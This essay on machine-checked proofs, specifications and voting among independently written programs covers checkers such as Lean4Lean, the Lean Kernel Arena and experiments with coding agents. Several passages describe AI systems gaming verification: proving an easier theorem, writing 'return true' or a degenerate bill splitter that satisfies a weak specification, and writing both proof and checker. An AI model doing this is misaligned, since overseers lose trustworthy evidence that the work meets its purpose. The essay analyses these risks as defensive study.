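Candle, a version of the LCF-style proof assistant HOL Light, uses CakeML to extend the same guarantee to a proof checker. Candle's developers proved that its machine code produces only theorems that follow from the rules of its logic. Milawa, by Jared Davis, begins with a simple checker and adds a series of more powerful ones. Before Milawa switches to a new checker, the current one must accept a proof that the new checker approves only what the original could have proved. Magnus Myreen and Davis later used HOL4 to prove Milawa sound, down to the machine code that runs it.

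All these proofs also had to be checked, by Rocq for CompCert and by HOL4 for most of the others. Users therefore trust a kernel that many people already rely on for other work, instead of trusting a compiler or a second proof assistant.

Another approach is to check one kernel against another, as Lean4Lean does. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) describes it as the first complete checker for Lean 4 apart from the official one. Lean4Lean is written in Lean, whereas the official kernel is written in C++. It runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel but can check all of mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Because Lean can also express proofs about Lean programs, Carneiro has begun to prove that the new checker follows Lean's logic. *Lean4Lean* (2026) reports that this proof is still in progress. However, because the checker is written in Lean, a bug in Lean's own compiler could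 affect both the checker and any program it checks.

Many other people have since written checkers for Lean. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public testing site, compares 36 entries, some of them variants of one program. In a 2026 round, the official kernel and Lean4Lean both rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the test set. Lean4Lean also rejected seven of the 150 valid ones, which wastes a user's time but doesn't let anything false through. Separately written checkers can still share mistakes, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts. Six of the weaker entries, written in five programming languages, accepted the same invalid proof.

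### Proofs from an author who may be cheating

Even a perfect kernel checks only what reaches it. Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious category. The manual then describes four levels of checking, each of which catches more than the one before:

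| Check | What it adds | What it still assumes, apart from a correct theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Two blue ticks in the editor | The kernel has accepted a proof of this theorem | Library authors are honest and have added no unsound axioms |
| A list of the axioms the proof uses | Reveals missing proofs and extra assumptions in earlier theorems | Library authors are honest |
| A second run through the kernel | Catches theorems that somebody added without a check | Nobody has attacked the computer or changed what the theorem means |
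| A tool called comparator | Guards against malicious proofs and bugs in a single checker | The logic, the tool and its sandbox are sound, and the checkers share no bug |

The second level matters because Lean has a command, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof. A theorem can show two blue ticks even if an earlier theorem it depends on ends in `sorry`.

To use comparator, a trusted person first writes the theorem in a separate file. The tool builds the untrusted proof in a sandbox, which keeps any harmful code away from the rest of the computer. It then checks the proof outside the sandbox with Lean's kernel, an external checker or both. It also confirms that the proof establishes the theorem in the trusted file, so a model can't pass by proving an easier theorem.

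In 2022, Paulson imagined a contractor who cuts corners on a verified operating system and hides this by tampering with how the proof assistant displays formulas. Designing proof assistants against such threats seemed paranoid to him. The Lean manual now recommends the comparator tool for high-risk cases, such as unaligned AI and proof competitions with large prizes.

### What Gödel's theorem rules out

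A proof checker can't fully certify itself. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) shows that a consistent formal system can't prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms.

Suppose Lean could prove that its kernel accepts only true statements. Since 0 = 1 is false, Lean could then prove that the kernel never accepts a proof of 0 = 1. That would be a proof within Lean that Lean's logic is consistent, which Gödel's theorem allows only if the logic is inconsistent. Such a proof would not reassure a sceptic anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including its own consistency.

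The theorem doesn't rule out proving that a kernel's code follows the rules of its logic, which Lean4Lean aims to do. Such a proof is about the program and doesn't establish that the rules are consistent. Similarly, Milawa's proofs about its own checkers are possible because they show only that each new checker is as trustworthy as the original. A stronger system can also prove a weaker one consistent. The soundness proof for Candle, for example, assumes a set theory strong enough to describe Candle's logic. Anyone who doubts that logic can then ask whether the set theory is consistent.

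Proof alone therefore can't end the regress of checkers, but people can accept the last checker on other grounds. Its rules fit on a few pages, mathematicians have studied similar rules for decades, and different people have written checkers that give the same results. Barendregt and Wiedijk note that certainty in mathematics has always ultimately rested on a person's judgement that the steps are right. A small checker like this meets the conditions for non-recursive checking because it is small, people can inspect it, and the model being checked did not write it. The last condition fails if a team lets the same model write both the proof and the checker.

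### Whether proof could replace reading the code

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to make formal verification a normal part of software engineering. The main obstacle so far has been cost. The seL4 microkernel, the core of a small operating system, had 8,700 lines of C in 2009. Its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, which is about 23 lines of proof and half a day's work for each line of code. For most software, bugs cost less than proofs like that. Kleppmann argues that language models will make proofs far cheaper, and that it doesn't matter if a model hallucinates, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

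Kleppmann would then prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code. People would describe the properties they want, and a model would write both the program and the proof. Nobody would need to read the code, just as programmers today don't read the machine code a compiler produces.

The comparison with compilers is weaker than it looks because a specification usually fixes much less than a program does. A compiler starts from a complete program, which fixes what the machine code must do for every input. The zlib theorem doesn't cover speed or the size of the compressed file, and most theorems of this kind don't cover whether a program leaks a password through the time it takes to respond. The model determines whatever the specification omits, and its choices may go unnoticed if nobody reads the code. Kleppmann accepts that the challenge will move to defining the specification correctly,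 but considers this progress because a specification is much quicker to write than a proof.

The argument also requires models to produce proofs for software of realistic size. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic built with AI agents in two weeks for under $20,000. The compiler could compile a working version of Linux. De Moura, who started the Lean project, asks whether AI could also prove the compiler correct, and answers "Not yet".

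A team that only confirms that a proof is valid can miss a wrong definition. Paulson wants proofs that people can follow without a computer, partly because reading them can expose such mistakes. If a step that should be difficult turns out to be trivial, or the argument takes an unexpected turn, the theorem may not mean what its author thought.

How much reading a proof saves depends on the program. The zlib theorem takes a few lines and covers a whole compressor and decompressor, but the specification of `splitBill` is longer than its code.

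## Why a proof cannot show that the specification is right

The theorem about `splitBill` treats the odd penny as a leftover and leaves open who pays it. Somebody at the table has to pay it for the restaurant to get its £10.00, so a specification of each person's share must include the penny. Most of that specification is easy to write in logic, but no proof can decide who should pay the penny.

### What each requirement rules out

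Here is a specification in Lean for the list of shares, in whole pence:

```lean
def FairSplit (total people : Nat) (shares : List Nat) : Prop :=
  shares.length = people ∧                  -- one share for each person
  shares.sum = total ∧                      -- the shares add up to the bill
  (∀ a ∈ shares, ∀ b ∈ shares, a ≤ b + 1)   -- no two differ by more than a penny
```

The table adds the requirements one at a time for a £10.00 bill among three people:

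| Requirement | An answer it rules out | Answers still allowed |
|---|---|---|
| One share for each person | A single share of £10.00 | No limit, including three shares of £3.33 |
| The shares add up to the bill | £3.33, £3.33, £3.33 | 501,501, including £10.00, £0.00, £0.00 |
| No two shares differ by more than a penny | £10.00, £0.00, £0.00 | Three, in which one person pays £3.34 and the others £3.33 |

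Requiring the shares to add up to the bill rules out the original Python function, which lost a penny, but it still allows a function that charges the whole bill to the first person. Requiring the shares to differ by at most a penny rules that out too. If the smallest share were 332 pence, the others could be at most 333, and the total would be too low. If the smallest were 334, the total would be too high. The smallest share is therefore 333 pence, and exactly one person pays 334.

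Logic can't determine who pays the extra penny, because the three requirements treat everyone alike. If Ann, Ben and Cat are at the table, any argument from these requirements that Ann should pay it works equally well for Ben once the names are swapped. Somebody has to add a rule, such as that shares never increase down the list (`shares.Pairwise (· ≥ ·)` in Lean). Ann then pays £3.34 if her name comes first.

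The restaurant could also charge the penny to the person who booked, or write it off. If it writes the penny off, £3.33 each is the right answer, and the requirement that the shares add up to the bill is wrong. So that requirement was a decision too, although it looks like arithmetic.

Proofs can still expose some faults in a specification. Wing writes in *A Specifier's Introduction to Formal Methods* that formal methods can be used to prove that a specification is realizable, meaning that something could satisfy it. This proof would fail for `FairSplit` with zero people, because an empty list of shares can't add up to £10.00. A team could also prove that two different lists satisfy the specification for the same bill. They would then know that they had left a question open, but they would still have to decide how to answer it.

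### Proofs that nobody reads

Computer scientists argued about the value of such proofs decades before language models could write them. According to McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, Alan Turing proved a small program correct in 1948. By the 1970s program verification was an established research field, but De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) predicted in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that it would fail.

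Their main argument was that mathematicians don't trust a theorem just because someone has published a proof. They explain the proof to colleagues, look for mistakes, find other proofs and use the result elsewhere. This can take years. One published proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before another mathematician found a fatal flaw. Proofs about programs are long and dull, so nobody would read them, and people would have to believe them blindly or not at all.

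Machine checking answers most of this argument. One letter in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979) compares a verifier to a compiler, whose output nobody reads either. In another, Harvey Abramson asks who would verify the verifier. A small proof-checking kernel is a better answer than either side had in 1979, because people can study it once instead of reading every proof. De Millo and colleagues also believed that nobody could verify a system large and flexible enough for real work. The seL4 proof has since shown that people can, at least for the core of an operating system.

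Their objection about where specifications come from has held up better. Somebody has to translate people's informal wishes into a formal program, and no formal method can check that translation. The letter that compares verifiers to compilers concedes that there is "no way of proving what users want". It separates program correctness from specification correctness, which is the engineers' distinction between verification and validation. Its example is a verified program that sends out a cheque for $0.00 because nobody had ruled that out.

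Leslie Lamport defended verification in his *Letter to the Editor* (1979). He later commented that De Millo and colleagues had argued against a view that only the most naive advocates of verification held, though he admitted there were quite a few of them.

De Millo and colleagues also claimed that a proof has value only if the specification and the program have independent origins. This is too strong as a point about logic, because a proof that the shares add up is valid whoever wrote the theorem. But the origins affect how much we can learn from the proof about intent. If a model misreads the request and writes both the function and the theorem, the kernel can accept the proof, and the checking is circular again.

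Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, considers the extreme case of a specification that is logically equivalent to "true". Every program meets it, and the proof takes one step. Ladkin uses this example to show that proofs about real programs are possible, but it also shows that a valid proof can establish very little about a program.

### A model with no moon in it

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Its radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, argues that a proof of correctness would probably not have prevented the false alarm. Programmers base both a program and its specification on a model, a simplified description of the relevant part of the world. A proof compares only the program with the specification, so it cannot show whether the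 model fits the world. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to call what a proof establishes "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

Smith's smaller examples resemble the bill. A program has to factor a number C, and its specification requires two numbers A and B whose product is C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14. The programmer then forbids 1 as an answer, and the next version returns −1 and −14. Both programs meet their specifications without doing what the programmer wanted.

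A specification can list many requirements and still omit an important one. A contract for a refrigerator might specify its temperature, power use, price and volume, but nobody would think to add that it mustn't fling objects across the room when the door opens. People reading the contract would assume this from common sense, but a proof checker uses only what is in the theorem.

In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Jon Barwise answers that every use of mathematics has this gap. He points out that nobody can prove that a mathematical model fits the physical world, yet people have good reason to trust models that keep predicting well. Models of computers are better than most, because people designed the machines. But Barwise agrees with Smith about the surroundings in which a program runs. A model of those may have to include users' beliefs, desires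 and skill with a mouse, and he thinks the solar system is far easier to model.

Machine-checked proof does almost nothing to answer Smith. A kernel could check every step of a proof about radar echoes without revealing that the model had left out the moon. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson, in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, attributes "virtually all accidents involving software" to unsafe requirements. Her claim is about accidents and doesn't extend to ordinary bugs, many of which are coding mistakes that a proof would catch.

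Smith overstates one point. He sees no more reason to believe the specification than the program when the two disagree. Logic alone gives no reason to prefer either, but people can often judge one more easily than the other. For example, most adults can understand the specification "A times B equals C", but few could follow a fast factoring program that meets it.

He also grants that attempting a proof is useful, because it forces programmers to spell out their model and often exposes mistakes in it. If an AI system writes the proof, teams may lose some of this benefit, since nobody on the team has to work out why a step fails.

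### Proofs about physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a computer is a physical process, and nobody can prove what a physical process will do. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

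The article provoked angry letters, and Barwise summarises the more careful replies. Bevier and two co-authors wrote that verification aims at accurate predictions about programs, not at certainty, and that physical circuits behave very much like the logical functions that describe them. They argued that denying such descriptions can be useful would mean denying that physics is possible. Dobson and Randell thought that advocates had oversold verification and that Fetzer had misread what the proofs were for. A proof shows that certain kinds of error can't occur, but nothing can show that a program will always run correctly.

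Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, thinks the argument works only against somebody who wants to give up all testing. Gerwin Klein told Paulson that the seL4 developers still test the parts the proof assumes are correct, the kernel's speed, and how it works with other software. They also test verified code to confirm that its interface is what they intended.

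By 1990 little of the dispute remained. In *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views*, part of an online discussion, Fetzer (1990) restated his position as two claims: that proofs give inconclusive evidence about how a program will perform, and that they should be one method among several. Charlie Martin, his opponent in the discussion, accepted both. Another participant, Ralph Johnson, objected that testing gives no absolute guarantee either.

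Fetzer's argument is therefore about the compiler, operating system and hardware in the trusted base, where verified compilers and ordinary testing can reduce the risk. It has no bearing on whether the specification is right. Even on a faultless processor, the warning system would still have reported the moon, and the original Python function would still have lost a penny.

### Where people can say what they want

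The remaining problem is smallest when a trusted program already does the job. If the restaurant wants its old till software rewritten in a new language, the specification can require both programs to give the same answer for every bill. Nobody has to decide who pays the odd penny, because the old software already applies some rule. But the new program will also reproduce every bug in the old one, unless the team lists exceptions.

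For a network protocol or a file parser, a published standard often takes the place of the old program. Its writers have already argued about the difficult cases, and they had no connection with the model that now writes the code. But most standards are in ordinary language, so somebody still has to translate them into logic, and Barwise notes that errors often enter at this step. If the model that writes the program also does the translation, the checking can become circular.

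Some properties are desirable in nearly every program, and the best known is memory safety, which means that a program never reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Experts can define it once for thousands of projects, so the definition gets far more scrutiny than a specification for a single program. This is why memory safety suited proof-carrying code. But the definition applies to so many programs because it leaves out what each one is for.

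A specification is hardest to get right when users find out what they want by using the product. In a letter in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, Richard Hill cites a survey of 69 data-processing organisations, which spent 48% of their staff time maintaining and improving existing software. Of that time, 40% went on enhancements for users and 17% on emergency fixes and routine debugging. The figures are from the 1970s, but they show how much work can come from changing requirements, even when the code does what its programmers intended.

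Fetzer suggested that people could safely rely on proof alone for a video game, because mistakes would do little harm. Martin replied that a proof could show that the game implements its specification, but would reveal little about how satisfying it is to play. Johnson proposed building a prototype as a way to test the specification.

Changing requirements also affect finished proofs. De Millo and colleagues saw no reason why a modified program should be easier to verify than the original. According to the reply in the letter that distinguishes two kinds of correctness, unchanged routines still meet their own specifications, so most of the proof survives. Even so, somebody has to find out what users want now.

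People can also know exactly what they want without being able to put it into logic. De Millo and colleagues mention SYNCHEM, a program for synthesising organic chemicals. It works if it synthesises the chemical, and they couldn't see how anyone would begin to formalise that standard. In such a case, an experiment is a much better way to judge whether the program works than a theorem.

Large systems usually contain several of these kinds of software. *The Specification Spectrum*, a 2026 essay on AI-written code, points out that a verified cryptographic routine or consensus engine still has to exchange data with unverified databases, caches and libraries. A team may therefore be able to state its intent precisely for the core of a system but hardly at all for the rest.

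### Proving only part of the specification

The usual reply is that a specification doesn't have to be complete to be useful. A proof that the shares add up to the bill rules out the lost penny for every bill and any number of people. The proof remains valid whatever the restaurant decides about the odd penny, unless it writes the penny off.

Johnson described how this could work in the Therac-25, a radiation machine. Several patients had died after treatment with it, and he believed that it had emitted too much power because of an operator's typing error. He would have put the command that turns on the beam in a single routine, which would reject any power setting above a fixed limit. As long as nothing else could turn on the beam, a short proof about that routine would show that no mistake in the user interface could raise the power above the limit.

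Nancy Leveson, an expert witness in two lawsuits over the machine, disputed this. She said the machine had released the correct radiation, but without the filter that should have reduced the amount reaching the patient. By her account, the software could have obeyed Johnson's power limit throughout the accident. A useful requirement would have covered the beam and the filter together. Johnson's method was sound, but he chose the wrong property because he misunderstood the cause of the danger.

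A partial proof can also do harm if people rely on it too much. De Millo and colleagues warned of a "Titanic effect", in which designers remove safeguards because they believe a system can't fail. They cite Euclid, a programming language meant for verification. Its designers made no special provision for handling errors at run time because they expected every program to be verified. The danger is greater when the team knows that a program is "verified" but not that the proof covers only some of the requirements.

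AI-written code adds another risk. Suppose a model has to write a bill splitter and prove only that there is one share per person and that the shares add up. The following function meets both requirements whenever there is at least one person:

```python
def split_bill(total_pence, people):
    return [total_pence] + [0] * (people - 1)
```

It is also easier to prove correct than a fair split, because the proof needs no division. A human programmer is unlikely to write it by accident, but a model that keeps trying until the kernel accepts a proof might arrive at it, much as StrongDM's agents arrived at `return true`. Omissions in a specification therefore matter more when the code comes from a process that searches for any program that passes.

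Partial specifications are easiest to justify when a property must hold whatever else users want, when breaking it would do serious harm, and when the team understands how that harm would come about. Memory safety usually meets these conditions, and so does the rule that a payment system must not create or lose money. Tests or people reading the code must still check the remaining behaviour.

### Whether a specification is easier to review than code

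Kleppmann's proposal that people stop reading AI-written code depends on the specification being easier to read. It often is when a result is simple to describe but hard to compute. For example, a sorted list has the same items as the original, in order, and that description fits every sorting program, however complex. The zlib theorem is short for the same reason.

A short specification can also hide an omission. *The Specification Spectrum* uses a test for a sorting function to show how a property can replace individual examples. The test checks that no item in the result is greater than the next, so a function that always returns an empty list would pass. Every line of the test is reasonable and easy to read, but none requires the result to contain the original items. Keeping a specification short makes such an omission only a little easier for reviewers to notice.

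For other programs, the specification is long. De Millo and colleagues give the example of the French national railway's payroll, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for travelling uphill and another for downhill. Both the program and its complete specification have to include all of those rates. In another of the 1979 letters, Joshua Turner argued that this is generally true, because a specification that a machine can read is itself a kind of program and will be about as long as the one it describes. Sorting is a counterexample to his general claim, but he was right about software that consists mostly of rules and exceptions. *The Specification Spectrum* similarly describes full formal specifications of chaotic real-world applications as often longer and harder to write than the code.

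Even a short specification can be hard to check. A restaurant manager can't read `∀ a ∈ shares, ∀ b ∈ shares, a ≤ b + 1`, and somebody who translates it into English may write what they expected to find. But the manager can look at answers that the specification allows. They would object at once to £10.00, £0.00 and £0.00. When they saw the three remaining ways to split the bill, they would have to decide who pays the extra penny.

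## Experiments with programs written independently from one specification

When several authors write the same program from one specification, a team can compare the programs' results on any input without knowing the right answer. How many mistakes this finds depends on how often the programs fail on the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee's formula explains why independently written programs tend to do so, but only experiments can show how large the effect is. Researchers have measured it with students and, more recently, with AI coding agents.

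### Twenty-seven programs for one missile system

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the first experiment designed to test whether separately written programs fail independently. Some earlier experimenters had counted an answer as correct whenever two versions agreed, so they could not have noticed a mistake that both versions shared.

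Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 Pascal programs for a hypothetical anti-missile system, all from a single specification. They could consult books but not each other. Each program had to read up to 100 radar points, test them against 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and use the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor. One condition was met if any three successive points were too spread out to fit inside a circle of a given radius. Each run produced 241 true-or-false answers, including intermediate results, and a program was counted as failing on an input if any of them was wrong.

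Another research group had used this problem and found ambiguities, so Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification first. Each finished program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program because using one set for all could have removed the same mistake from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program, which had gone through several million tests.

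Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But 1,255 inputs caused at least two programs to fail, and two of those inputs caused eight to fail.

If failures are independent, the programs' individual failure rates determine how many inputs should make at least two of them fail. The chance of this on any one input is 1 minus the chance that no program fails, minus the chance that exactly one does. *Reliability via N-version programming*, a 2026 post on the blog The Shape of Code, gives an expected count of about 127 for a million inputs. The standard deviation is about 11. The actual count was about 100 standard deviations from the prediction, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

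Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. For example, students had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. They could do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 180° if that point is in the middle and 0° if it is at an end, but more than one student handled only one of these angles. The fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. Even the student with the most experience in real-time systems wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in others.

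### What the critics said, and what voting gained

Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former students blamed Knight and Leveson's result on a casual programming process. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they could find no evidence that the critics had tested their own programs for independence. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics tested 20 versions of another program and also rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently.

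The reply also reports that different faults, some in unrelated parts of the code, could make programs fail on the same input. A team therefore can't assume that two programs won't fail together because their bugs look different. More testing isn't a reliable remedy either. In a later study of eight programs, extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made versions fail together. Knight and Leveson suggest that people who write tests tend to make the same mistakes as people who write programs.

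They never claimed that voting was useless. On average, a single program failed about 700 times in a million tests, and a majority of three failed about 40 times. That is a large improvement, but if the programs had failed independently, a majority would have failed only about once.

### The same specification, given to coding agents

Ron and colleagues gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents, which are language models inside a tool that lets them write files and run programs. They used 23 models in five such tools, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and asked each model for one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69. The agents received the same kind of material as the students, including 15 worked examples, and no hint about which method to use.

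Of the 69 programs, 48 passed 200 random tests. Only four of the other 21 gave a wrong answer. Five crashed immediately, and in the remaining twelve cases the agent didn't deliver the required program.

On a million new inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the 115 expected if failures were independent. This ratio is lower than the students' factor of ten largely because of one bad program. It failed 10,469 times, more than all the others combined, which raised the number of joint failures expected by chance. Without that program, the expected number falls to about 31, while the actual number stays at 429.

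Nearly all these joint failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which is determined by the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs computed the circumcircle instead, the circle that passes through all three points. The two circles are the same for some triangles but not for flat ones. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), a circle of radius 5 is enough, but the circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle wrongly rejects them.

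Changing the language or the tool did not reliably prevent this mistake. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of these pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. Codex was an exception among the tools, since none of its 11 accepted programs failed.

### How much a vote of three helps

Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and took the majority output of each group as its result. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The share with no failures rose from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups. Ron and colleagues present this as the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

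The averages exaggerate the gain, because the program with 10,469 failures supplies more than half of the average for single programs. Two sound programs can easily outvote it. But a team could also have found it more cheaply, since another 200 random tests would have had about an 88% chance of exposing it. The table shows the average number of failures per million inputs with and without that program, next to the students' results:

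| Programs | One program | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 27 by students | about 700 | about 40 |
| 48 by coding agents | 387 | 131 |
| The same 48 without the worst one | 173 | 123 |

Voting helped the agents' programs much less than the students'. The students made many different mistakes, and at most eight of their 27 programs failed on any one input. The published figures for the agents imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, and that 16 of these failed on no others. Any group with at least two of the 18 therefore fails 419 times. All other groups fail at most ten times, and nearly all never fail. Counting the groups this way gives exactly the 11,844 failure-free groups that Ron and colleagues report.

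On those 419 inputs, a program picked at random is wrong 37.5% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 31.3% of the time, and a majority of five would be wrong 26.6% of the time. Voting therefore protects well against mistakes that few programs make, but does little against a mistake that more than a third of them share.

Comparisons between agents and students need some caution. The Shape of Code notes that agents whose programs failed the 200 tests had no chance to fix them. The specification has also been public for decades, so some models may have been trained on it. The experiment used only one specification and one program per combination, so a second run could produce a different number of circumcircle programs.

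### When the reference program decides what counts as a failure

In both experiments, a program counts as failing when its output differs from the reference program's. Ron and colleagues wrote their reference program in Python and checked it with 82 tests of its own. Its handling of the circles is geometrically correct. But if they had used the circumcircle too, they would have counted the 30 correct programs as failing on those 419 inputs and the 18 faulty ones as passing.

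Some of the other failures are questionable. Two conditions test whether an angle is less than π − ε or greater than π + ε, where ε is a given number. The specification lets programmers measure the angle clockwise or anticlockwise, because either direction should give the same answer. But it also requires them to compare numbers to only six significant digits, which can make the answer depend on the direction.

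Suppose that the angle is 0.500001 radians and π − ε is 0.500003. The angle is smaller, so the condition holds. Measured the other way round, the angle is 5.783184 and the limit π + ε is 5.783182. To six digits both are 5.78318, so the angle doesn't exceed the limit and the condition fails. The reference program measures the first way, and some programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro measured the second way. These counted as failures in the experiment, even though the specification allows both ways.

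Ron and colleagues attributed most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That is true of the angles, but the circle conditions clearly require checking whether the points fit inside a circle, and the circumcircle programs got this wrong. Four of the 1986 students also had trouble with rounding because they compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. Knight and Leveson attributed this to a poor understanding of numerical analysis and believed that none of the shared faults came from an ambiguous specification.

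An oracle can also require something that has little to do with the calculation. One task in the study by Almeida and colleagues was to list the prime factors of numbers such as 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1. Programs by language models failed often on nearly all of the 99 inputs, whereas most human programs passed. The paper suggests that many models may have missed the exact output format that the oracle required. The statistics can't distinguish this from a shared mistake in arithmetic.

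### Twelve models on 224 problems

One missile specification can't show how common shared mistakes are in general. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 problems from programming contests. Twelve models attempted each problem in five languages and with three kinds of prompt, including one that asked for an unconventional solution. The researchers discarded the 40.8% of programs that failed any of three basic tests, a screening step similar to that in the earlier experiments.

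They first counted how often pairs of programs failed on the same tests. If two programs each fail 6 of 30 tests, they would be expected to share 1.2 failures by chance (6 × 6 / 30). On average, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance on ordinary inputs, and 71.8% did on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. This baseline assumes that all tests are equally hard, so part of the excess comes from the effect of varying difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described.

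To measure what this costs, Nogueira and colleagues compared the benefit of voting with the benefit it would have had under independence. Suppose that single programs solve 80% of problems, a vote among independent programs would solve 90%, and the real vote solves 84%. Voting has then delivered 4 of a possible 10 points, or 0.4 of the available gain. They found these values:

| Programs in the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
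|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| All from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in one language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| All from one kind of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Using different models helped most, different languages helped a little, and different prompts hardly helped. Five programs achieved no more of the possible gain than three, and five from one model achieved slightly less.

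Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. The paper defines reliability as passing every test, but it reports that only about two thirds of the retained programs did so, which is lower than the 0.88 given for one program. The comparison between kinds of panel is therefore more informative than these absolute figures.

The results depended heavily on the choice of models. In votes of five, the best pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, realised 0.69 of the possible gain, while one pair of weak models did worse than its members did on average alone. No panel beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which reached 0.98 alone. Its most reliable panel, with GPT-4.1 mini, reached 0.97.

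*Enhancing LLM Code Generation with Ensembles* (2025) reports a better result for panels. Its method collects programs from several models and picks the one most similar to the others in text and behaviour. On HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, this solved 90.2% of the tasks, compared with 83.5% for GPT-4o, the best single model. On the harder LiveCodeBench it solved 50.2%, compared with 43.4%, so the chosen program was still wrong on about half of the tasks. These panels may have had more to gain because their best model was further from perfect.

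Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs for 15 of the problems. In one problem, most of the 34 faulty programs had the same underlying fault, even though they failed in 16 different patterns. The answer depended on where values lay on a grid, but the programs used only overall quantities such as the grid's size. In another problem, 254 programs used a method that was too slow for large inputs, and four models wrote 209 of them.

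The strongest models in the study shared fewer failures with other models than the weak ones did, so panels of better models might achieve more of the gain. The study did not test the largest models available. Programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together, especially on edge cases. The study also excluded problems that nearly every model solved or nearly every model failed, so its figures describe tasks of medium difficulty for these models.

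### What disagreement reveals and agreement hides

A majority vote discards useful information because it returns an answer without reporting that the programs disagreed. On the 419 inputs where 18 of the 48 agents' programs failed, three programs picked at random are all right 23.5% of the time, all wrong 4.7% of the time, and disagree the remaining 71.8% of the time. A vote returns the wrong answer in 31.3% of cases, but a team that investigates every disagreement would miss the mistake in at most 4.7%.

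When the programs disagree, someone still has to find out which is right, and the majority answer is unreliable. In 26.5% of cases, two programs share the circumcircle mistake and the third is correct. A person can find the right answer by sketching the three points on paper, because they only have to check one input instead of a long program.

A disagreement between programs sometimes raises a question about the specification. One task that Almeida and colleagues used starts from a rule that halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. The program receives two numbers, i and j, and has to report the longest such sequence for any starting number between them. Programs written by people failed about 43% of the time on 3,725 of the 5,000 test inputs, and much less often on the rest. Exactly 3,725 inputs have i larger than j, so many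 programmers probably assumed that the smaller number would come first. If one program relies on this assumption and another doesn't, comparing their outputs on a single such input reveals it, and the customer can say whether the order matters.

The restaurant could use the same method. Suppose three models each write a bill splitter, and the programs divide £10.00 among three people. One drops the odd penny, one charges it to the first person, and one charges it to the last. The manager can see from the disagreement that the request left something unspecified. A majority vote couldn't pick an answer, because all three differ.

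But if all three models charge the penny to the first person, the manager never hears about it. The outputs look the same whether the models agreed because the specification settles the matter, because they made the same arbitrary choice, or because they made the same mistake. We can learn little from the experiments about how often models make the same arbitrary choice. Nogueira and colleagues, for example, chose contest problems because each has one correct behaviour, and they removed six that allowed several valid outputs.

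Agreement among programs also can't show that the specification is right. The 27 agent-written programs that never failed agreed on all 241 answers for each of a million inputs. This is good evidence that they follow the specification on inputs like these, but not that its 15 conditions correctly distinguish a missile from other objects, such as the rising moon.

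## Experiments with models that test and review code

Having one model write a program and then having the same model or another test or review it takes less computation than having several models write the same program. But the checker can repeat the mistake of the model that wrote the code. Recent experiments measure how often this happens, and whether it helps to hide the code from the checker, use a different model, or bring in outside information.

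### Tests written with and without the code in view

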